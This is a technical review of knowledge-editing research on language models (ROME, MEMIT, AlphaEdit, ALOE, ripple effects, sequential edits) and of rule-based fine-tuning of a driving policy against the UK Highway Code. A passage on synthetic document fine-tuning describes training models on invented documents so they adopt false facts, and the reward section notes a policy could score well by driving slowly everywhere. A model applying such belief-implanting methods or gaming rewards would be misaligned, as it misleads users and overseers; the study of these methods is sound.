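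The two edits in the example also differ in how they affect questions in other formats. After the edit to A, layer B still contributes 6 points towards "Seattle". If a question in another format uses B and C but not A, the total is 7 and the model gives the old answer again.

### Editing where the model looks the fact up

In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) tested whether old answers survive in this way. They distinguished components that look up a fact from components that turn it into an answer. Causal tracing measures only the effect on the answer, so they expected edits guided by it to favour the answering components and leave the stored information in place.

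To find the lookup stage, they used facts about 1,567 athletes who each play one of three sports. At every layer, they trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to read the athlete's sport from the network's state. The layers where the probes' accuracy rose quickly were the ones adding that information. CounterFact has too many different answers for such a probe, so they first found the components that wrote directly to the answer, and then the feed-forward modules that supplied those components.

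They fine-tuned only the lookup modules of three models with 7 to 9 billion weights, changing 16 or 64 facts at a time. The training loss rewarded the new answers and penalised changes to other facts and to ordinary text. For comparison, they instead trained about the same number of weights in places picked out by causal tracing or at random, or trained the whole network.

When the researchers edited randomly chosen athletes, only the edits to the lookup modules carried over well to multiple-choice questions. Their accuracy on the new answers was more than 40% higher than with the other localisation methods. The researchers also retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and asked about the other half. Models edited at the traced locations recovered up to 63% of the old answers, while those edited at the lookup modules recovered about 20%.

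The relearning test matters for driving because developers keep fine-tuning their policies. If an edit only masked the habit of rolling through stop signs, the habit could return after an update unrelated to stop signs.

Probes gave a similar result. After edits based on causal tracing, probes could still recover almost every athlete's original sport from the early layers. But Guo and colleagues had used probes to choose the lookup layers for this task, so this result is less independent than the other two.

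The advantage did not appear in every task. When the researchers changed every athlete in one sport to golf, most choices of location worked about equally well. The relearning test was informative only for the randomly chosen athletes, because in the other tasks the old answers either came back too easily or did not come back at all.

These results agree with Hase and colleagues about causal tracing, since edits based on it often did no better than training the whole network. Guo and colleagues chose one set of modules for each model and type of fact, after a partly manual analysis, so the results also do not show that each fact needs its own location. So knowing how a network recalls a type of fact can make edits more durable, even if tracing a single fact does not help an engineer choose a layer.

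### Watching an edit inside the model

*KNOWLEDGEDEBUGGER* (Benz, Stöpler and colleagues, 2026) describes an interface for exploring edits. A researcher types a prompt and sees, for each layer, the ten words that the network's state makes most likely. The interface also shows the rank of the wanted answer, the causal trace, the size of the weight change, and how well the edited model still predicts ordinary text. Researchers can apply ROME, MEMIT and other editing methods in any order, switch them off again, and save the run for others to repeat.

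The traced layer changed when Benz and colleagues reworded a fact. In GPT-2 XL, the location of the Eiffel Tower traced to layer 16, 12 or 20 depending on the wording. For the Space Needle, one rewording moved the trace from layer 18 to 14. These are a few hand-picked prompts, but they show a practical problem with using tracing to choose a layer.

The tool also shows how an edit overrides a fact. For the prompt "Elon Musk was born in", words related to South Africa first appeared among the top ten in layer 39. After a ROME edit at layer 17 that changed the answer to Germany, "Germany" was the top word as early as layer 24. Benz and colleagues conclude that the network processes the new answer differently from the original.

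Some researchers now edit without tracing first. *CounterMoral* (2026), which applies ROME to moral judgements instead of facts, edits the layer that a software library sets by default.

The image edits by Yang, Akhtar and colleagues give some support for choosing which layer to edit separately for each error, but editing the same layer every time might have worked just as well if that layer had been a better choice than the network's last layer.

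### Behaviours and procedures

Driving depends less on knowing facts than on choosing the right action for the conditions. *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers* (Ramnauth and Scassellati, 2026) compared five kinds of learning in the language model Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers trained low-rank corrections in an early, middle or late quarter of the layers, or in all layers.

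The model learned five kinds of things. The first was a new fact, such as the capital of an invented country. The second was a behaviour that depends on a condition, such as asking for the recipient when a request to write an email does not name one. The third was a procedure, such as the setup, activation and verification a device needs before it is ready. The other two were the meaning of a new word, which the model learned best in the early layers, and cause and effect, which it learned best in the middle layers.

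Their three scores closely match efficacy, generalisation and locality. For the behaviour, locality means not asking for a recipient when the request already includes one.

| What the model learned | Layers trained | Efficacy | Generalisation | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact | Early | 32.4% | 20.4% | 37.6% |
| Fact | Middle | 38.0% | 35.3% | 46.9% |
| Fact | Late | 52.1% | 63.1% | 57.1% |
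| Fact | All | 89.6% | 82.0% | 33.3% |
| Behaviour | Early | 84.1% | 88.2% | 73.1% |
| Behaviour | Middle | 88.0% | 90.4% | 85.8% |
| Behaviour | Late | 93.1% | 87.6% | 64.2% |
| Behaviour | All | 94.0% | 94.2% | 89.6% |
| Procedure | Early | 74.9% | 33.8% | 44.0% |
| Procedure | Middle | 75.6% | 62.4% | 76.4% |
| Procedure | Late | 60.0% | 58.7% | 82.0% |
| Procedure | All | 82.7% | 68.7% | 75.1% |

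Among the restricted versions, those trained in the late layers learned facts best, whereas ROME and MEMIT edit early-to-middle layers. The tasks differed, since Ramnauth and Scassellati taught the model new facts and ROME overwrote old ones. The best layers to train may therefore depend on the task and training method as well as the type of knowledge.

The late layers learned the behaviour's action better, while the middle layers learned better when to withhold it. The difference in locality was 21.6 percentage points and went in the same direction in all five models tested, although each Llama result averages only three training runs.

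A driver's response to a school bus similarly combines an action (stop) with a condition (the red lights are flashing). If the result carried over to driving, a developer who tested only buses with flashing lights would choose the late layers, and the car might then also stop for buses that were simply parked. But the table gives little reason to restrict the training to some layers, because training all of them gave the best result on all three scores for the behaviour. For facts, training all the layers gave the best efficacy but the worst locality. Part of its advantage comes from having four times as many layers to train, though the main differences between the restricted versions remained when the researchers roughly equalised the number of trainable weights.

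The number of examples also affected locality. Training all layers with two examples per rule produced a model that chose the right action in 96% of direct tests but never withheld it when it should have. With four examples, the model withheld the action in 68% of the cases where it should have, and with twelve examples, in about 95%. The score of zero with two examples may exaggerate the problem, because a correct answer required a special label and the untrained model also scored zero.

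### From language models to driving

None of these experiments involved driving, and the results varied a lot between language models. Across the five models, the choice of model explained more of the variation in the overall pattern (34.2%) than the kind of learning did (25.0%). Ramnauth and Scassellati used the number of examples that suited Llama for all five, which may explain some of the difference between models. An engineer therefore cannot assume that the middle layers of a driving policy determine when to apply a rule just because Llama's middle layers do.

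Engineers could trace a driving policy by adding noise to the part of the image that contains a speed sign, restoring one internal state at a time, and measuring how far the planned speed returns to its original value. Choosing which states to restore would be harder than in a sentence, because a sign fills different patches of the image as the car approaches and nothing corresponds exactly to the last token of a subject. The result would also vary with the scene, as the traced layer varied with the wording.

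Editing a network where information is easiest to find can miss the fault. Alpamayo often detected an obstacle without planning to stop for it. Probes would lead engineers to its image features, but these were already correct and had too little influence on the plan. To find out where a change helps, the engineers could train different groups of layers in turn and compare the planned paths with and without the obstacle.

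## Whether an edited fact spreads to its consequences and lasts

When a new traffic rule says that a sign limits the car to 10 km/h, the car must also brake earlier, allow more time to clear an intersection, and stay behind a cyclist who is doing 15. The rule must also keep working after developers make hundreds of later changes. An edit can pass the tests of efficacy, generalisation and locality and still fail to meet either requirement. Researchers have studied these two requirements in language models because it is easier to list the consequences of a fact than those of a driving rule.

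### The consequences of one fact

In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) call the consequences of an edit its ripple effects. An edit that changes Lionel Messi's team to Inter Miami should also change the league he plays in and the country he lives in. They derive six tests from their main example, an edit that gives the musician Prince a false sibling, Nicholas Carminowe.

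| Test | Question after the edit | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | Who is Nicholas Carminowe's sibling? | Prince |
| Compositionality I | What do Prince's siblings do for a living? | Carminowe's profession now counts |
| Compositionality II | Who are the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | Carminowe now counts, because the founder is Prince |
| Subject aliasing | Who is the sibling of Prince Roger Nelson? | Carminowe |
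| Preservation | Who else is Prince's sibling? | Still Tyka Nelson |
| Relation specificity | Who is Prince's mother? | The same as before |

Cohen and colleagues' benchmark has 4,000 edits with an average of 19 to 27 questions each, none more than two steps from the edited fact. They scored only edits that had worked, and only questions the model had answered correctly beforehand, so a wrong answer can't be due to a failed edit or to something the model never knew.

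Averaged over the six tests, methods that change the weights scored between 38% and 66%. They scored at least 86.8% on aliases in every setting, but much lower on most other consequences. In GPT-2, ROME scored only 26.5% on the logical questions. It also scored 37.6% on relation specificity, so editing one fact about a person often spoiled the answers about others. MEND, the method of Mitchell and colleagues, did better on logic (39.1%) but scored only 13.6% and 17.0% on the two kinds of composition.

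In GPT-J, ROME scored 53.8% on the logical consequences of randomly chosen facts, but 5.5% when the facts were about popular subjects, which have many more related facts to update. A speed limit is probably more like a popular subject, since so much of driving depends on it.

Putting the new fact in the prompt after the words "Imagine that", without changing the weights, gave the best scores. With the 7-billion-weight LLaMA, this beat ROME by 29 points on average. GPT-3 averaged between 78% and 90%, depending on the group of facts, although it scored only 31% on the logical consequences of facts about popular subjects. Cohen and colleagues found that it often declined to answer these questions.

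Among 200 of ROME's failures in LLaMA, the model gave the old answer in 20.5%, avoided answering in 45%, and gave a wrong or unrelated answer in 34.5%. A driving policy can't avoid answering, because it has to output a path at every moment.

All these models date from 2023 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence of how a current model would do. But researchers are still working on the problem, for example in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026).

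### Why earlier success rates were too high

Even the scores for the edited fact were often too high. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, used six editing methods to correct questions that three language models had answered wrongly. Their collection, QAEdit, has 19,249 questions from three standard question-answering datasets. About 96% of the edits succeeded on the test that editing papers normally use, but 38.9% succeeded on an ordinary question-answering test.

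Harder questions explain little of this gap. When only the test changed, success fell from 95.6% to 43.8% on ZsRE, an older collection of facts, and from 96.5% to 55.7% on CounterFact.

The two tests differ in four ways. In the usual test, the model receives the question in the exact words of the edit, with no instructions before it. The test uses teacher forcing, so at each step the model receives the correct answer so far instead of its own output. It cuts the output to the length of the correct answer. It scores the share of tokens that match, so a partly correct answer gets partial credit.

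Suppose an answer has four tokens, and the model gets each one right 90% of the time when the previous ones are right. With teacher forcing, its average score per token is 90%. Without it, one mistake can lead to others, and the whole answer is right only 66% of the time (0.9⁴).

Cutting the output hides a different kind of error. One edited model, asked when April Fools' Day ends, produced "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd". The correct answer was "April 1st", so cutting the output removed the incorrect part.

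Yang and colleagues measured each difference separately on 3,000 questions with Llama-3-8B. When their results are put in sequence, the scores fall as the test becomes more realistic. The GRACE and WISE methods store edits in added memory modules.

| Test (each row adds one change) | Fine-tuning | ROME | MEMIT | GRACE | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual editing test | 100.0% | 98.5% | 96.5% | 99.8% | 90.8% |
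| Instructions before the question | 93.7% | 93.0% | 90.7% | 41.2% | 83.8% |
| No teacher forcing | 80.0% | 85.1% | 78.6% | 3.6% | 59.2% |
| A language model judges the whole answer | 75.1% | 78.3% | 70.4% | 0.3% | 48.2% |
| The model decides where to stop | 52.8% | 55.6% | 52.9% | 0.0% | 10.8% |

The size of each drop depends on the order of the changes. Without the instructions, ROME's score falls from 95.4% to 47.8% when the model has to end its answer on its own, partly because instructions help a model do this.

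Testing a driving policy on recordings has the same weakness as teacher forcing, because an early mistake can't lead to a later one. A new stopping rule could score well on recorded approaches to a sign and still fail when the policy has to drive the whole approach itself.

### A thousand edits in a row

A company that edits its policy would do so repeatedly, as laws change and faults are found. Yang and colleagues tested repeated editing by making 1,000 corrections one after another in the same model. On the ordinary test, the methods then averaged 9.3% for efficacy and 21.3% for locality. ROME scored 0.1% in all three models, while the best method, a form of fine-tuning, scored 40.5%.

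In a smaller experiment that showed how this happens, researchers used MEMIT to make 100 edits in five batches of 20, retesting the earlier batches after each new one. The first batch initially worked well but became less effective with each new batch, and later edits were less effective even when first made.

*AlphaEdit* (2024), a widely used remedy, restricts each edit to directions orthogonal to the keys of the facts to protect. If those keys are the columns of K₀, the method applies a projection P that removes the part of any key that lies in their span. Because PK₀ = 0, an edit of the form ΔP leaves every protected output unchanged.

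The two-input layer from the image-editing example shows the effect. The layer outputs every key unchanged, and the edit should make the key (1, 1) produce (0, 2). If the key (1, 0) is protected, the projection leaves only the second input free, and the new weights are

W' = [[1, −1], [0, 2]]

The protected key still produces (1, 0), but the output for the key (0, 1) changes from (0, 1) to (−1, 2), a larger shift than the edit caused without protection. As with the motorway sign in the toy policy, protecting one input moves the change to another. If the protected keys use every direction at least a little, no direction is completely free, so an editor has to treat the weakly used ones as free and accept some damage there.

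Later results for *AlphaEdit* depend heavily on the model. In *KLOD*, Jeong, Kim and Kang (2026) made 3,000 edits from CounterFact. In Llama3-8B-Instruct, *AlphaEdit* reached 80.3% efficacy but only 15.8% locality, and the model's average score on five general tests fell from 62.1 to 25.5. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, *AlphaEdit*'s efficacy was zero.

### When a long series of edits stays stable

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, trace the collapse to the growth of the edited weights. They compare three ways to make edits one at a time. A method can ignore its earlier edits, as standard MEMIT does; protect them along with other knowledge, as *AlphaEdit* does; or calculate at each step the weights that making all the edits so far in a single batch would have produced.

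A layer with one weight shows the difference. Suppose the old knowledge counts as 4 and each edit counts as 1. In the worst case, every new edit requires another change of 1 in the same direction. An editor that ignores earlier edits moves the weight by 1/(4 + 1) = 0.2 each time. An editor that protects them moves it by 1/(4 + t) at edit t. The batch solution after t edits moves it by t/(4 + t) in total.

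| Edits made | Total change, history ignored | Total change, earlier edits protected | Total change, batch solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 1.17 | 0.71 |
| 100 | 20 | 3.14 | 0.96 |
| 1,000 | 200 | 5.41 | 0.996 |
| 10,000 | 2,000 | 7.70 | 0.9996 |

Liu and colleagues prove that the same pattern holds for whole layers. The worst-case change grows linearly with the number of edits if the editor doesn't account for earlier edits, and logarithmically if it protects them. With the batch solution, the change stays below a fixed limit. The proof assumes that each request stays below a fixed size, which is no longer true once a model is close to collapse.

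The editor can update the batch solution without redoing earlier edits. It stores a running sum of the keys' outer products, Σkkᵀ, and uses it to calculate the next weights from the current ones.

In experiments with 10,000 single edits, editing methods that did not account for earlier edits failed within a few hundred edits. Methods that protected earlier edits lasted for thousands, but in one comparison both ordinary MEMIT and *AlphaEdit* had failed after 2,000. With the batch solution for MEMIT, Qwen3-8B still produced 91.3% of the new CounterFact answers after 10,000 edits, down from 98.8% after the first 1,000. Its scores on general language tests changed little.

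However, a stable model can still give many wrong answers about neighbouring facts. The CounterFact locality score was 11.3% after 1,000 edits and 8.8% after 10,000. How much of that shortfall the edits caused depends on the unedited model's score.

The guarantee also has conditions that a car company might not meet. The editor has to calculate every requested change from the original weights, so the developers must keep a copy of them. The edits match the batch solution exactly only for one edited layer, or for several layers with independent goals, and rounding errors can build up. A company that fine-tunes its policy between edits replaces the original weights, and would have to recalculate the earlier edits from the new weights.

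### What to write and where it should apply

*ALOE* (Li, Xu and Xu, 2026) divides an edit into two problems: what the network should now produce (the write problem) and which inputs should trigger it (the address problem). An edit to someone's birthplace should apply to every wording of a question about where they were born, but not to a question about their employer. In a car, the write would be "slow to 10", and the address would be every view of the new sign but no view of the old one.

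With ROME and MEMIT, inputs similar to the edited one always receive part of the edit. *ALOE* adds a gate to prevent this. For an input h, the edited layer outputs

Wh + u · g(h)

where u is the write and g(h) is the gate, a number between 0 and 1. The gate compares the direction of h with a learned address and stays at exactly 0 unless the match exceeds a threshold. Li and colleagues train the addresses on rephrasings of each edit, on unrelated prompts, and on prompts about the same subject with a different relation. They then adjust them on the states that occur while the model is producing text, and set the thresholds.

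The researchers tested between 839 and 1,301 edits at a time in three models with 7 to 8 billion weights. Efficacy was 95.5% to 99.9% and locality was 98.1% to 100%, but generalisation was only 21.7% to 47.2%. In one model, the gates opened to 0.86 on average for the original wording but only to 0.06 for rephrasings.

So the new fact was stored, but most rephrasings did not retrieve it. When the researchers left out the step that sets the thresholds, locality fell by 96.5 points while generalisation rose slightly. A car with the same fault would obey the new sign on streets like those in its training footage and ignore it elsewhere. Developers would see this as a failure to learn the rule, although the remedy would be to improve how the network retrieves the rule rather than to store it more strongly.

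### A proposed limit of thirteen edits

*ALOE* improved locality but reduced generalisation. In the doctoral thesis *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo (2026) argues that perfect locality and perfect generalisation cannot be achieved together, and that it is possible to calculate how many edits a model can take before the damage becomes noticeable.

The argument starts from superposition, the hypothesis that a layer receiving d numbers stores more than d features, so their keys must overlap.

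As in the two-input layer, changing the output for a key that is a sum of other keys also changes the output for at least one of those keys. If the keys of the unedited features span the whole key space, every edited key is a weighted sum of them, so any edit changes at least one other output.

Guo goes further and estimates the average disturbance from one edit as at least

(c/√d) · ‖v' − v‖ · (1 − 1/α)

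where v' − v is the change in the edited output, α = n/d, and c measures how much the keys overlap. If each edit has size η and the model can tolerate a total disturbance of τ, the budget is

K* = τ√d / (cη(1 − 1/α))

For Llama-2 7B, the thesis uses d = 4,096, α = 2.1, c = 1.10, η = 0.87 and τ = 0.1, which gives a predicted budget of 12.8 edits. In the experiments, ROME left 90.8% of a sample of trivia facts intact after 10 edits, 84.1% after 15 and 58.1% after 50. Across four models of different sizes, predicted budgets ranged from 4.7 to 12.8 edits, and observed budgets from 5 to 13.

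The impossibility result is sound for a linear layer, but the exact budget is much less certain. Guo chose the tolerance so that exceeding it would cause a measurable loss on the same trivia test that then confirmed the prediction. Tolerances between 0.05 and 0.15 give budgets from 6 to 19. The proof gives c as about 0.8 for random keys, and using that value instead of 1.10 raises the budget from 13 to 18.

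It matters more that the formula adds the disturbances as if every edit pushed in the same direction, although Guo describes the edits as independent. Independent disturbances partly cancel, so their total grows with the square root of the number of edits, and the same tolerance would allow about 160 edits (12.8²). The prediction of 38 edits for MEMIT also fits badly with the thesis's own measurements, in which retention was 90.4% after 15 edits and 83.7% after 25.

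"Generalisation" also has a narrower meaning in the theorem than in most editing research. It requires only that the edit work at its own key, not for rephrasings, so it is closer to efficacy. "Locality" is stricter than usual, since any numerical change in a layer's output violates it, even one too small to alter an answer.

Finally, the proof covers only edits that add a fixed matrix to a linear layer. It does not apply to *ALOE*, whose gate is not linear and can stay at exactly zero for a neighbouring input. Even some linear methods work for far more than thirteen edits in practice. Li and colleagues report that after 1,266 KnowEdit edits to Llama-2-7B, *AlphaEdit* had 96.9% efficacy, 80.1% generalisation and 100% locality. After 839 CounterFact edits to the same model, its generalisation was only 12.9%, so the choice of facts makes a large difference.

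*KLOD* also suggests that the trade-off is not fixed. Ordinary fine-tuning keeps raising the probability of the new answer and does not control what happens to the other words. *KLOD* stops raising it at 85% and penalises changes in how the remaining probability is divided among the other words. If the new answer starts at 10% and two other words have 60% and 30%, those two should end up at 10% and 5%, still two to one.

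After 3,000 CounterFact edits in Llama3-8B-Instruct, this raised locality from the 1.9% achieved by a strong fine-tuning method to 44.8%, but lowered generalisation from 55.8% to 47.4%. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it raised locality from 8.1% to 29.5% and generalisation from 55.2% to 68.1%. Jeong and colleagues calculated these scores with teacher forcing, so the efficacy and generalisation figures in particular may be too high.

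### Original facts that remain after an edit

An edited model that gives the new answer may still contain the old one. Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) tested this in *One Mask to Rule Them All* by trying to undo edits they had made with ROME and MEMIT, such as one that changes the model's answer about what Marie Curie discovered from radium to krypton.

They trained a mask, which marks the weights in the edited layer to keep or set to zero. Training favored masks that made the original answer more likely than the new one, removed few weights, and otherwise kept the model's behavior as it was before the edit. The same mask had to work for 3,000 different edits. If each edit had overwritten its own fact in its own place, a single mask should not have been able to reverse edits outside its training set.

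On 1,700 new edits, however, one mask made the original answer more likely again in 68% to 82% of cases, depending on the model and editing method. The mask removed 4.5% to 15.3% of the weights in the layer. In 60% to 78% of cases, the model's top prediction returned to what it was before the edit. Applying the mask before editing reduced the success rate of the edits from 98% to 38%.

They attribute this to an unusually strong signal from the edited layer. In GPT-2 XL, the correct answer had an average probability of 4.5% before editing, while the new answer had 87% after a ROME edit. Later layers attend too strongly to this signal, so the original fact no longer reaches the output. This fits the relearning test by Guo, Syed and colleagues, in which many old answers came back after retraining on other facts.

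It would also explain why an edited fact fails to spread to its consequences. A question that depends on the fact indirectly may not trigger the strong signal, in which case the model would answer from what it learned before the edit. Holmov and colleagues draw this conclusion only for ROME and MEMIT, and their largest model had 7 billion weights. The mask also doesn't show where the original fact is stored. It could be in the edited layer, or the other layers could supply it once the signal is gone.

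### Training on invented documents

In synthetic document fine-tuning, a language model writes news articles, textbook passages and commentary that take the new fact for granted, and developers train a second model on them. This uses far more examples than ROME, which changes the weights at one point, but the texts can include the fact's consequences as well as the fact itself.

*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) compares this method with one that uses fewer documents per fact. For the first, the researchers trained 25 models on one fact each, with 10,000 documents per fact. For the second, they trained a model to accept whatever facts its instructions listed, using 200 to 500 documents for each training fact. This model held on to a false fact better than an ordinary model given the same fact in its prompt. But it abandoned the fact more easily than the 25 models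 did when a user argued against it over several turns.

This qualifies the good ripple scores for facts in the prompt, because a model that can work out what follows from such a fact may still drop the fact when someone challenges it.

*Believe It or Not* (2025) studies how deeply models hold facts learned from such documents. The original Llama model rated the documents on most subjects as highly synthetic, often nearly as synthetic as documents that opened with a warning that they were synthetic. It still adopted the facts when trained on them. After training, each model rated documents on the subject it had been trained on as more realistic than the original model had.

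Plausibility mattered, though. When the researchers varied the procedure, the two most effective changes completely stopped the models from adopting egregiously false facts. Traffic rules are rarely that implausible, but one that contradicts most of the policy's earlier training, such as driving on the left, might also be harder to teach.

The closest equivalent for a driving policy is a large set of simulated drives where the new rule applies, like those Smirnova and colleagues used to teach traffic signs. A ripple test would add scenes in which the sign matters only indirectly, such as a slow cyclist inside the 10 km/h zone. To check whether the rule lasts, the developers would have to rerun the same scenes after every later update.

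## Training a driving model against the UK Highway Code

Developers can write a traffic rule as a program and use it to score the actions a policy tries, instead of collecting drives that obey the rule. Dagda, Asodia and colleagues (2026), in *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules*, did this for parts of the Highway Code, the UK's official guide for road users. Their three checks require a car to adapt its speed to the conditions, keep a safe distance from the vehicle ahead, and give way to pedestrians and cyclists who have priority. The policy, a vision-language-action model with 2 billion weights, passed 92.9% of the checks after behaviour cloning and 97.6% after further training on the scores.

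### From a sentence to a check

As the UK government's summary *The Highway Code* explains, the government added a hierarchy of road users to the code in January 2022, with those most at risk in a collision at the top. Under the rule reproduced in Driving Theory 4 All's *The official Highway Code*, a driver turning at a junction "should give way to pedestrians crossing or waiting to cross".

Dagda and colleagues broke such sentences into predicates, which are statements that are either true or false, such as "a pedestrian is waiting to cross". A separate model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, looks at the camera image and marks each predicate true or false. The weights of this labeller stay fixed. A logic program called PyReason then combines the predicates. In simplified form, the condition for junctions is

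must give way = the car is turning AND a pedestrian is crossing or waiting to cross

Other conditions cover zebra crossings and crossings with traffic lights. If one of them holds, the program checks the policy's proposed action, which is a throttle value from 0 to 1 and a steering value from −1 to 1. A simple motion model predicts the car's speed a moment later. The action scores +1 if the car starts to slow down and −1 otherwise. If nobody has priority, the rule is inactive and scores 0.

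The check is cruder than the rule. The Highway Code uses "should" for junctions and "MUST" for zebra crossings, because only the zebra crossing rule is a legal requirement, but both count the same in the score. A car could also pass the check by slowing slightly and then driving on, even though giving way means letting the pedestrian cross. Dagda and colleagues don't explain how they score a car that has already stopped, or how a throttle value between 0 and 1 represents braking.

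### The reward

The speed check calculates four speed limits, one each for the road layout, other road users, weather and visibility, and applies the lowest. The distance check multiplies a normal stopping distance by the largest of four factors. If heavy traffic doubles the distance and fog multiplies it by 1.5, the car has to keep twice the normal distance, not three times.

The reward for an action *a* combines the scores of the *n* active rules with a penalty for departing from the expert's action *a\**:

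reward = (sum of the scores) / n + 0.05 × (rules passed) / n − ‖a − a\*‖²

The last term is the squared difference in throttle plus the squared difference in steering. The expert is an automated driving program in the CARLA simulator. Without the penalty, the policy could earn a perfect score by driving very slowly everywhere.

Passing a rule instead of failing it adds 2.05/n to the reward, where n is the number of active rules, while changing the throttle by an amount d subtracts d². If only the throttle has to change, obeying always gets a higher reward than copying an expert that breaks a rule when one or two rules are active. With three, copying the expert gets a higher reward if obeying would take a throttle change of more than 0.83. With ten, this threshold would drop to 0.45, so adding rules weakens each one unless the developers also reduce the imitation penalty. The reward doesn't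 rank the rules, so if a car can obey only one of two conflicting rules, both choices get the same rule score and the one closer to the expert's action gets the higher reward.

### When the expert does not give way

Suppose the car is turning, a pedestrian is waiting at the kerb, and the expert drives on with a throttle of 0.5. The speed and priority rules are active, and the car is well below the speed limit. The car slows down if the throttle is below 0.2, but the policy outputs 0.3, which is also too high. During training, the policy tries four actions chosen at random around its output, which here differ only in throttle.

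Dagda and colleagues compared three training methods, which convert the rewards into "advantages" differently. Training makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Dr. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each reward. GRPO does the same, then divides by the group's standard deviation. GDPO applies both of GRPO's steps to the rule reward and the imitation penalty separately, then subtracts the scaled penalty from the scaled reward.

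| Throttle | Priority score | Rule reward | Imitation penalty | Total reward | Dr. GRPO | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (expert) | −1 | 0.025 | 0 | 0.025 | −0.40 | −0.95 | +0.14 |
| 0.3 | −1 | 0.025 | 0.04 | −0.015 | −0.44 | −1.04 | −0.27 |
| 0.1 | +1 | 1.05 | 0.16 | 0.89 | +0.47 | +1.10 | +0.52 |
| 0 | +1 | 1.05 | 0.25 | 0.80 | +0.38 | +0.89 | −0.39 |

The direction of the update is the average of each advantage multiplied by its throttle minus 0.3. This average is −0.07 for Dr. GRPO and −0.17 for GRPO, so a gradient step lowers the throttle in scenes like this one. For GDPO it is +0.01, which slightly raises the throttle although the rule requires the car to slow down. GDPO scales the imitation penalty and the rule separately, which makes them count equally, so the expert's illegal action gets a positive advantage and releasing the throttle completely gets a negative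 one.

Once the policy has learned to give way, GRPO can push it back towards more throttle. If all four actions pass, with throttles of 0, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.15, their rewards differ only in the imitation penalty. Dr. GRPO's advantages are then between −0.07 and +0.06, but GRPO divides by a small standard deviation, so its advantages range from −1.4 to +1.3. Averaged as before, GRPO's advantages give +0.06, a push towards more throttle about a third as strong as the earlier push towards less. Dr. GRPO's give only +0.003.

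GRPO and GDPO also penalise departures from the behaviour-cloned policy, which almost never gave way. As in *MindDrive*, a term that preserves old behaviour can hinder the wanted change. Dr. GRPO omits this penalty, which Dagda and colleagues suggest is one reason it did best.

### From nearly every time to never

Dagda and colleagues used about 20,000 CARLA images for behaviour cloning and about 3,600 others for testing. When training on the rules began, the policy broke the priority rule nearly 100% of the time. A likely reason is that the expert program reacted to red lights and obstacles ahead, so it may rarely have slowed for someone waiting at the kerb.

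With GRPO and GDPO, violations fell during the first three passes through the data, then stayed between 10% and 35% with frequent spikes. With Dr. GRPO, they were almost zero by the third pass and stayed there. Dr. GRPO also had zero violations in the final test. The other two methods did better in the test than during training, probably because the training figures include random variation in the actions.

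The violation rates for single rules below follow from the average scores that Dagda and colleagues report.

| Test images | Behaviour cloning only | GRPO | GDPO | Dr. GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 4.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Following distance | 12.7% | 10.8% | 10.1% | 10.1% |
| Priority | 100% | 5.9% | 5.9% | 0% |
| All checks | 7.1% | 2.7% | 2.6% | 2.4% |

A policy that always broke the priority rule could pass 92.9% of all checks because that rule was rarely active. If the overall rate pools all active checks, the figures are consistent only if about 1% of those checks concerned priority. In that case, about 3 of the 4.7 percentage points gained overall came from the speed rule and about 1 came from the priority rule. If the speed rule was active in every image, the priority rule was active in roughly 50. Zero violations in 50 independent images would be compatible with a true violation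 rate of up to about 6%. Images from the same drive are not independent, so that limit could be higher.

It is also unclear how much the priority reward contributed. When Dagda and colleagues retrained the Dr. GRPO policy without it, priority violations rose to only 6.1%, far below the original 100%. They rose almost as much, to 5.4%, when the speed reward was left out and the priority reward was kept. Dagda and colleagues conclude that each rule mainly teaches the behaviour it describes, but these figures provide little support for that conclusion in the case of priority. The comparison also puts following-distance violations at 5.9% with all three rules in the reward, whereas the average score implies 10.1%, so the two sets of results may count violations differently.

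Some of the improvement may come from more imitation training. After behaviour cloning, the policy's throttle was off by 47% of the full range on average, and training with the rule reward and imitation penalty reduced this to 19%. A policy that had learned to copy the expert better might have broken fewer rules from the start. Training another policy with only the imitation penalty would show how much the rule reward added, but Dagda and colleagues do not report this test.

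### Errors in the scene labels

The same labeller supplies the predicates for training and testing, so the test cannot reveal the labeller's mistakes. Suppose pedestrians have priority in 100 scenes, but the labeller misses this in ten of them. The rule is inactive in those ten, so the policy gets no reward for yielding there. If the policy yields in the other 90 scenes but not in those ten, the measured violation rate is 0%, although the true rate is 10%.

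Dagda and colleagues do not report how accurate the labeller was, although CARLA records what is actually in each scene. One result suggests that it made mistakes. On icy roads, the policy passed only 43.6% of the speed checks after behaviour cloning and all of them after training on the rules, but the researchers describe collecting data only in clear and rainy weather. If the labeller labelled wet roads as icy, the policy learned to slow down for ice on roads that were only wet, and its pass rate rose as a result.

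### Obeying by slowing down

A car can satisfy all three checks by going slower. On straight roads, the Dr. GRPO policy braked in 38.7% of cases, compared with about 30% for the other two methods, and accelerated in 4%, compared with about 10%. Some of this extra braking was for pedestrians and vehicles ahead, but the study doesn't report how often the policy slowed down without a reason, which would be the test of locality for this rule.

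Other researchers penalise needless caution directly. In *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving*, a 2026 study of self-driving cars that follow passengers' requests, the penalty for an unnecessary stop equals the reward for a correct one. Rewards based on distance did not make the car stop reliably, so the developers added a virtual leader, an imaginary vehicle for the car to stop behind.

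Pass-or-fail scoring also makes no distinction between driving 1 km/h over the limit and driving 40 km/h over it. *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead uses signal temporal logic, which measures how far an action is from satisfying or breaking a rule. The paper gives the example of briefly exceeding a speed limit to avoid an obstacle, which would receive the same pass-or-fail score as any other speeding.

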